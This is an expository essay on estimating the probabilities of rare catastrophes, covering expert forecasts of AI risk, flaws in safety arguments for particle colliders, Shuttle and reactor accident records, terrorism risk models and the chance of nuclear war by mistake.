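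The typical expert ended with a 3 per cent probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster with 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The experts were more pessimistic in general, but especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. That was probably long enough to clear up misunderstandings, so the gap seems to reflect different starting assumptions, like the pessimist's and optimist's priors for nuclear war.

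By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

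Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

The experts' better record on the four benchmarks is only limited evidence that their view of extinction deserves more trust. All four benchmarks depend largely on the pace of AI progress, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on clean hydrogen, which made them less accurate. They predicted a cost of $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

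The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would have done little to settle the dispute over extinction. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

A larger survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used Delphi. The study, led by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100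 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12 per cent, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 were still at least 5 per cent. The experts judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

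These figures are much higher than those from the tournament, but they refer to much milder outcomes. A single large hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent across categories, and that experts may have pictured different safeguards. The probabilities also cannot simply be added up, because one disaster could count in several categories.

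The selection of experts probably raised the estimates. Some experts volunteered, and each assessed the risks they specialised in. People who worry about a risk are more likely to volunteer or to specialise in it. The survey had no seed questions (questions with known answers), so we can't tell how well calibrated the panel was. Its confidence intervals, such as 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion and would stay narrow even if most of the panel made the same mistake. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages, although the top five had almost identical severity scores.

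## Testing whether a very small probability can be believed

Event trees, historical records with no catastrophes, and expert panels can all produce probabilities as low as one in a billion. Nobody can check such a figure by waiting to see what happens, but an outsider can check the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning usually matters more than the result.

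### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion does so on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The report supplies P(X | A), but the reader wants P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it does. Then

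P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. An extra one in a million makes no practical difference to an ordinary risk of 10 per cent.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some retractions are for fraud, and medicine is an imperfect guide to physics or engineering, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

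The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces heat underground, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three kinds of error:

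P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

A second argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The total in the example then drops to about 1 in 500 million. But if the two arguments share a tenth of their possible flaws, perhaps because both rely on the same theory of gravity, the total is about 1 in 10 million. The chemical plant's backup pumps failed because of the same common-cause problem.

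### The collider safety reviews

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. One influential paper used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

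The argument in that paper has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk the paper reported. They add that RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument left out how observers' own survival affects the evidence.

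The safety conclusion in this example still held after the correction, because Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was below one in a trillion a year. Thomas, who rejects corrections of this kind, would presumably say that the original argument did not need one. Even so, whichever view is right, some capable physicists or philosophers made a mistake about a risk to the whole planet.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, the main worry was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 review gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

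- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and it has come to no harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

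Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster if a flaw existed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low, and called for more analysis by a group that included people from outside physics.

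The obvious reply is that the last term of the formula is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The answer depends heavily on that value, as the one-in-a-billion example shows when the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
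| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A physicist could defend one of the lower rows, because many flawed arguments have true conclusions, and a mistake in a paper about black holes does not make dangerous black holes likely. But every reader has to guess the last term, and one who takes the reported figure at face value has in effect set it close to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the probabilities in risk management generally are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever they cannot avoid a choice.

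The formula is most useful for showing which further work would help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that such an estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. Lowering the estimate to 10⁻⁵⁰ would not reassure anyone who doubted the theory behind it, but a second argument based on a different theory might.

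Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two dangers cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper, concluding that even someone who thinks they are 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise a probability estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

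### What the analysts left out

The most worrying flaw in a probabilistic risk assessment is usually a missing scenario. Analysts call the possibility that one is missing "completeness uncertainty". Kaplan and Garrick agree with an imagined critic that the real list of scenarios is infinite. They reject the critic's conclusion that no finite analysis deserves trust, because the list for any alternative people build will be incomplete too.

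Their remedy is to give the "other" category a probability, like any other scenario, by applying Bayes' theorem to the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Suppose 100 plants like the earlier chemical plant have each run for 30 years without an explosion from an unlisted cause. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated risk after those 3,000 plant-years is 0.5/3,000, or 1 in 6,000 a year for each plant. This is 15 times the risk the analysts calculated for breakdowns of the main pump, so the category for everything they forgot would dominate the result. The estimate would fall only slowly with more years without such an explosion.

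The method is also biased. Kaplan and Garrick note that analysts would have added any unlisted scenario to the list once it occurred. The number of surprises is therefore always zero, even in an industry that has one every decade. It would be better to count how often past accidents were missing from the lists analysts used at the time.

One way analysts search for omissions is failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail and what would follow. NASA did this for the Space Shuttle, but the method is poor at finding unexpected interactions between parts. In 2003 insulating foam from the Shuttle's fuel tank punctured the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) points out that tests of separate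 subsystems tend to miss such interactions, and that flight-testing the whole vehicle often enough would cost too much.

Outside reviewers may notice what the designers take for granted. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a National Research Council committee spent 14 months auditing NASA's risk assessment. Ord and colleagues suggest going further, with a "blue team" that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. Analysts can also have someone else repeat the calculation, or they can test the model on smaller, more common accidents.

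Since none of these searches can prove a list complete, Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated risk, based on the history of rockets, reactors and other machines. For a new system with familiar technology and little time pressure, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk. For new technology built to a tight schedule, with cost or schedule given at least as much priority as safety, it is about four times the calculated risk, and in extreme cases up to nine times. They would drop the margin only once the failure rate has levelled off, after at least 125 flights or other cycles of operation. These multipliers are rough, and most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, but using them is better than adding no margin, which is the usual practice.

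### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a rare case in which risk estimates can be compared with results. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

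The data did not support the managers' estimate. About 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one NASA study replaced a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40 with an assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

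Managers also treated successful flights as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before the 25th shuttle flight, when a failed seal destroyed *Challenger*. In one case the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. A seal had failed in a test only when it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

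NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, a rate of 1 in 67.5 flights. For each estimate, the table shows how likely at least two losses would have been if that estimate had been right for the whole programme.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 234 (a limited assessment in 1998) | 11% |
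| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 39% |

Two losses are enough to rule out the managers' figure and cast serious doubt on 1 in 1,000, but too few to show whether the engineers were right. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

NASA's later assessments look more accurate. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) estimated the risk at 1 in 85, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and noted that this agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights up to then. But the model was built after both accidents, so the agreement is a weak test. The largest item, at 31 per cent of the risk, was a strike by a tiny meteoroid or piece of space debris, which had never destroyed a Shuttle.

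In Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA's model was applied to earlier flights.

This hindsight estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, far worse than even the engineers had thought. At that rate, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* had about a 12 per cent chance of happening, so they were lucky but not extremely lucky. Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over those early flights and fell mainly in steps after the two accidents, when NASA finally dealt with the causes. A change in how workers applied the tank's foam, made to avoid using Freon, raised the risk by about 80 per cent.

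Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate the risk that a careful assessment would have found just before *Challenger*, without knowledge of the two accidents. They concluded that the true risk was about five times that estimate. This implies that the assessment would still have put the risk at very roughly 1 in 60, which would have been a clear warning. The factor of five is uncertain, because hindsight can make the flaws that proved fatal look more dangerous than they were.

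### Reactors

Benjamin and colleagues also compare the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* with the actual accident record. The study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2014, three such accidents had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 5,000. That rate was four times the prediction but within the study's stated upper limit of 3 per 10,000 reactor-years.

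The comparison is loose. The study covered American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. But the same tsunami caused all three, so they are not independent evidence.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor instruments, which the study had not included in the relevant calculation, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. They class only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction. This suggests that the calculation was reasonable for the scenarios it included and that most of the error came from those it left out.

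The Fukushima plant had defences against tsunamis, but its owner had not prepared it for one large enough to flood the emergency power supply. The Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that earthquake data for the area go back to the year 840. After the disaster, an analyst used these data to study the probability of such an accident, assuming either a constant rate of great earthquakes or the rising rate that the records suggest. Some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping, but either calculation was possible before the plant flooded.

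Small samples can refute a low estimate much more easily than they can confirm one. Many nuclear experts in the 1970s expected about one meltdown in a million reactor-years. If they had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been less than one in a million. The study's own estimate fits better, since it implies a 4 per cent chance. A single accident is harder to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can disprove that Fukushima was an extremely rare event that happened to occur.

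Famous disasters are also a biased sample, because people seldom check an estimate when nothing went wrong. The Apollo moon programme is a counterexample. Jones reports that a NASA risk assessment gave it less than a 5 per cent chance of success, and that the administrator stopped such work for fear of the publicity. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon and lost none in space. Jones credits extraordinary effort, partly inspired by awareness of the danger, but the estimate may have been too pessimistic.

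### Black swans

Some critics think that analysts should stop calculating the probabilities of rare disasters. The best known is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and seems predictable only afterwards. The rarer an event is, the more data an analyst needs to estimate its probability, and the less data there is. If the distribution has a heavy tail, one event can outweigh all those on record. A turkey that a farmer has fed for 1,000 days has its strongest evidence of safety the day before it is slaughtered. Taleb would rather build systems that can withstand shocks than try to predict the shocks. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* (Kutler, 2021) describes the book as more of an opening argument than a fixed rule.

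Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, replies that industry and government have used these images as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. A black swan represents epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knew the event was possible, while a perfect storm represents aleatory uncertainty, because several known kinds of bad weather coincide by chance. Bayesian probability can combine the two. She accepts that statistics are often insufficient and that risk analysis cannot predict accidents. The purpose of the analysis is to help people decide what to strengthen and which near misses to watch. She also says, in *'Black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (Servick, 2012), that events nobody could have imagined are extremely rare.

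Terje Aven takes a position between them. He defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge. It may be unknown to everyone, unknown to the analysts but known to others, or known to the analysts and dismissed as too unlikely. Analysts can guard against the second and third kinds by consulting more people and re-examining their assumptions. Aven still uses probabilities, provided they come with the usual judgement of the knowledge behind them.

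The accidents described here mostly support Paté-Cornell. Engineers had seen eroded seals before *Challenger* and foam strikes before *Columbia*, and Japan had centuries of earthquake records. Taleb's objection is stronger for wars and financial crashes, where analysts cannot trace most of the causes to parts they can test. His advice to build in resilience is also useful for reactors, since an emergency generator on high ground works even if engineers misjudge the height of the wave. But resilience costs money, and an organisation that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to decide which shocks to prepare for.

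### A checklist for judging an analysis

1. List the assumptions behind the probability, and ask what the result would be if the weakest one failed.
2. Compare the result with the chance of a serious error in the argument. If the result is much smaller, look for a second argument before trusting it.
3. Check whether the supporting arguments share a theory, a data set or a team.
4. Find out who searched for missing scenarios, how they did it, and whether any of them had a reason to want the project stopped.
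5. Look up past accidents in the field and count how many came from outside the analyses of their day. Add a margin to match.
6. If the estimate agrees with the historical record, check whether the analysts already knew that record when they built the model.
7. Ask for any rare scenario that the analysts left out on purpose, who decided to leave it out, and why.
8. Compare the estimates of the people who work on the system with those of the people who answer for its budget and schedule.
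9. Ask what evidence would show that the estimate is ten times too low, and how long it would take to appear.

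## Hazards that depend on someone's choice: terrorism and nuclear war

When an event tree starts with someone's decision, the probability of that decision depends on the defences, so analysts have to work it out as part of the analysis. Putting guards on a railway station, for example, may well make an attack on a nearby stadium more likely, because terrorists can see the guards and change their plans. Fitting a better backup pump, by contrast, does not make other parts of a plant more likely to fail.

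### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States combined 22 federal agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Several of the methods it used to decide which targets to protect relied on a simple formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does.

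In an invented example, analysts think a city has a 10 per cent chance of a terrorist attack this year, made up of 8 per cent for the station and 2 per cent for the stadium. Either attack would have an even chance of success. A successful one would kill 100 people at the station or 90 at the stadium. The formula gives

station: 0.08 × 0.5 × 100 = 4 expected deaths
stadium: 0.02 × 0.5 × 90 = 0.9 expected deaths

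The city can afford to cut an attack's chance of success to 10 per cent at the station alone, or to 30 per cent at both places. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker studies the defences and picks the target with the most expected deaths.

| Defence | Expected deaths, by the formula | Expected deaths, if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Station only | 1.7 | 4.5 |
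| Both places | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The formula implies that the city should protect only the station. If the attacker adapts, this mostly moves the attack to the stadium, and protecting both places would save far more lives.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, raises several other objections. The formula ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose a gate is unguarded on half of all days, and an attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time on those days and never on the others. The average vulnerability is 40 per cent, but an attacker who watches the gate can wait for an unguarded day and succeed 80 per cent of the time. Adding up scores can also mislead when, for example, two power stations back each other up, because losing either one does little harm but losing both causes a blackout. Cox also considers the three numbers subjective and ambiguous,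 and argues that ranking targets by their scores does not show how best to divide a budget.

An estimate can affect the risk it describes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked possible attacks. If the attacker avoids the top-ranked attacks because the defender will be ready for them, the ranking becomes false. If the attacker instead chooses the attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will seem to predict the attack correctly.

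Records of past attacks can also mislead about which type of attack is more effective. In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, because elite attackers, who are better at both, have nearly always used A. Elite attackers succeed 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Since B works better for both groups, strengthening defences against A on the basis of the overall rates would push attackers towards the more effective method.

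Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula in 2010 as a useful first indicator of risk. In response to criticism, Ezell said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. Ezell's point is reasonable for describing today's risk, since a well-informed guess is better than none. But even a good estimate of today's threat may be wrong once the defences change, so it is a poor guide to which defences to buy.

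### The bioterrorism review

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of a deliberate release for each of 28 biological agents. It used a large event tree, with experts supplying the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the method and concluded unanimously in 2008 that the department needed a better one. The committee wrote that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the 2006 assessment, the probability that terrorists would choose an attack did not depend on how much harm the attack would do.

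The committee also found that the calculation of the expected number of attacks was mathematically wrong, and that the model of how disease would spread needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. The department had also divided its results by an undisclosed constant, so readers could see which agents ranked highest but not how large the risks were. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department corrected these problems.

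In the Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, officials said they valued the review and would use whatever in it was credible and substantiated, which left them free to reject the rest.

### Modelling the attacker

The committee suggested three ways to model terrorists as people pursuing goals. One was a decision tree, which has forks for both choices and chance events. An analyst who draws the tree from the attacker's point of view assumes that the attacker takes the best available option at each choice.

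An example from Brown and Cox shows how an attacker's knowledge can change the best defence. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who had to choose without learning more would pick B, which suggests concentrating on B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

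The committee's second suggestion was a model with three steps. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought, such as a stockpile of drugs. Cox recommends a similar approach with only the first two steps. If a dollar buys the same protection at either place, the city's best plan is to cut an attack's chance of success to about 28 per cent at the station and 32 per cent at the stadium. Both targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, and the expected number of deaths is 2.8.

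The third suggestion was a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own choice. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that the standard theory assumes each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, although terrorists hide theirs. The theory also tends to recommend expensive defences, because it assumes that opponents will do the most damage they can, and many are less ruthless or less calculating.

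Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, takes the side of one decision-maker and treats everything unknown about the opponent as uncertain. For the city, it might work like this:

1. The analysts score a successful attack by its value to the attacker. They give the station 100 points, but do not know how much the attacker would value the publicity from hitting the stadium, so they allow anything from 60 to 160.
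2. A computer draws a score for the stadium from that range thousands of times. Each time, it multiplies both scores by the chances of success and finds the attacker's best target.
3. The share of draws in which each target comes out best is the probability that the attacker would choose it. With equal protection at both places, the attacker chooses the stadium 60 per cent of the time. With protection only at the station, the attacker always chooses the stadium.
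4. The city compares its own expected losses under each defence. It expects 4.5 deaths if it protects only the station and 2.8 if it protects both places equally.

The analysts could give the attacker the option to do nothing, which would let them estimate how far the defences deter an attack. They may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions, for example by careful calculation or by copying past attacks. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty", and analysts can include it by assigning a probability to each way of deciding.

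The analysis is harder when the attacker may also be modelling the defender. The defender could then reason about what the attacker thinks the defender will do, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond two such steps, except in highly structured games such as chess, so analysts can usually stop at two. They acknowledge that all these methods still take considerable effort.

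Adversarial risk analysis replaces a guess about the probability of attack with guesses about the attacker's motives. This is an improvement, because motives probably change less than targets do when a city puts up barriers. But attackers may still know things that the analysts do not. Brown and Cox would instead consider all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. They would also spend more on resilience, such as a power grid that keeps working after losing a substation, because it helps against storms and accidents as well as attacks.

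### Nuclear war by mistake

A nuclear war could start deliberately or by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a war between the United States and Russia in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. A fault tree suits this danger better than it suits terrorism, because a false alarm can result from a random failure, such as a faulty computer chip, rather than from someone's choice.

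They base their model on the American warning system and assume that the Russian one works in much the same way. When a satellite or radar indicates a possible attack, operators investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms it, officers hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. The president might have up to half an hour if the missiles seem to come from Russian territory, but almost no time if they seem to come from a submarine near the coast.

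In the fault tree, an AND gate joins a serious false alarm, a failure to recognise it as false and a decision to launch. An OR gate joins the ways this could happen in calm times and in a crisis. During a crisis, one unresolved alarm from just one type of sensor can reach the president.

Barrett and colleagues had to find a value for each part of the tree:

- **Crises:** The most likely rate is 2 per cent a year, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. The highest is 6 per cent. Each crisis lasts from 13 to 30 days.
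- **False alarms:** American records from 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year. There were two threat assessment conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four.
- **Nuclear terrorism:** A terrorist's bomb might look like an attack by the other country. Its probability comes from a 2005 survey of security experts by the office of Senator Richard Lugar.
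- **The decision to launch:** No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues start from a prior in which every probability is equally plausible, and update it with the few known cases.

The last input is the weakest because they know of only one false alarm serious enough to make a leader consider an immediate nuclear response. It happened in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket. With that prior, one alarm without a nuclear launch gives an average probability of 1 in 3 that the next one will lead to a launch. This figure depends much more on the prior than on the evidence.

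The median estimate is 0.9 per cent a year, or about once in 110 years. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent, or from once in 5,000 years to once in 14 years, a 350-fold range. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times lowers the median to 0.3 per cent and widens the interval to a 5,000-fold range. The historical record can't narrow the estimate much, because the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, like the 81 years without nuclear use, rule out only the highest rates, in this case those above about 8 per cent a year.

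The model also estimates the effect of possible remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify false alarms, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both countries were on lowered alert half of the time, the median would fall to 0.5 per cent. The second result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a country on lowered alert cannot launch by mistake.

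### The National Academies' study

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, called for leading scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study. The National Academies' resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews the methods but does not estimate the risk.

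The study's committee identified seven overlapping types of scenario that could lead to nuclear war. For example, a country might attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, a conventional war might escalate, or a third party might draw two nuclear powers into a war. The estimate by Barrett and colleagues leaves out most of these scenarios.

The committee found very little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, and noted that analysts often have only experts' opinions to rely on. It doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would be useful for policy. But it thought risk analysis could help with narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to register a given level of radiation. It concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers and easier to explain than absolute ones (National Academies).

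The study's second phase, also published in 2023 in abbreviated form, examined how the US government uses these methods. It found many analyses of particular questions but few of the overall risk, partly because each agency assesses what matters to its own work. The committee urged the government to develop specific assessments of the risk that someone will use nuclear weapons (National Academies).

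### Do the numbers help?

Paté-Cornell argues that verbal judgements of risk mix facts with the feelings of the people making them, and do not allow a rational comparison. The Cuban missile crisis shows how numbers can reveal disagreement. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Both might have called the danger serious, which would have hidden the more than 30-fold difference between their estimates.

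Analysts can also use numbers to compare remedies when the total risk is very uncertain. If leaders are ten times less likely to launch than Barrett and colleagues assume, the estimated risk falls about tenfold, but moving the submarines would still cut it by about two-thirds.

Critics reply that such figures make political guesses look like measurements. In the Lugar survey, 79 experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Scouras points out that most of them must have been wrong, whatever the true figure was. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey, think its design probably inflated the answers. According to Brown and Cox, research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions about foreign leaders and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses.

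Even the comparisons can depend on political assumptions. In the model, ordinary false alarms reach a country's leader far more often than false alarms caused by nuclear terrorism. But Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists would strike at random times, and they acknowledge that attackers might wait for a crisis. They also warn that a country might promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a surprise attack. Scouras raises a similar doubt about disarmament, because smaller arsenals would make a nuclear war less destructive but might make one more likely.

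The numbers are therefore more reliable for some remedies than for others. A better radar filter removes false alarms without giving either country much reason to change its plans, so analysts can probably use a fault tree to estimate how much it would help. If a remedy changes what the other side can gain by attacking, they also need a model of how that side would respond.

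## Deciding whether a risk is tolerable

Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, someone must still decide whether the risk is tolerable. Regulators can set a fixed limit, require every precaution that is worth its cost, weigh total costs against total benefits, or plan for the worst case. These rules often lead to the same decision for ordinary hazards, but they can lead to very different decisions for rare catastrophes.

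### Starr and Farmer

In the 1969 paper in *Science* that helped start the field, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use people's existing behavior to estimate what risks they accept. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities with the benefits of those activities. People seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station.

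Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, commented on Starr's results and noted that analysts can also survey people about their preferences. Starr's method is weak because people may put up with a risk they don't know about or can't avoid. It is weaker still for a disaster that has never happened, because people's behaviour towards it may show only that they have never thought about it.

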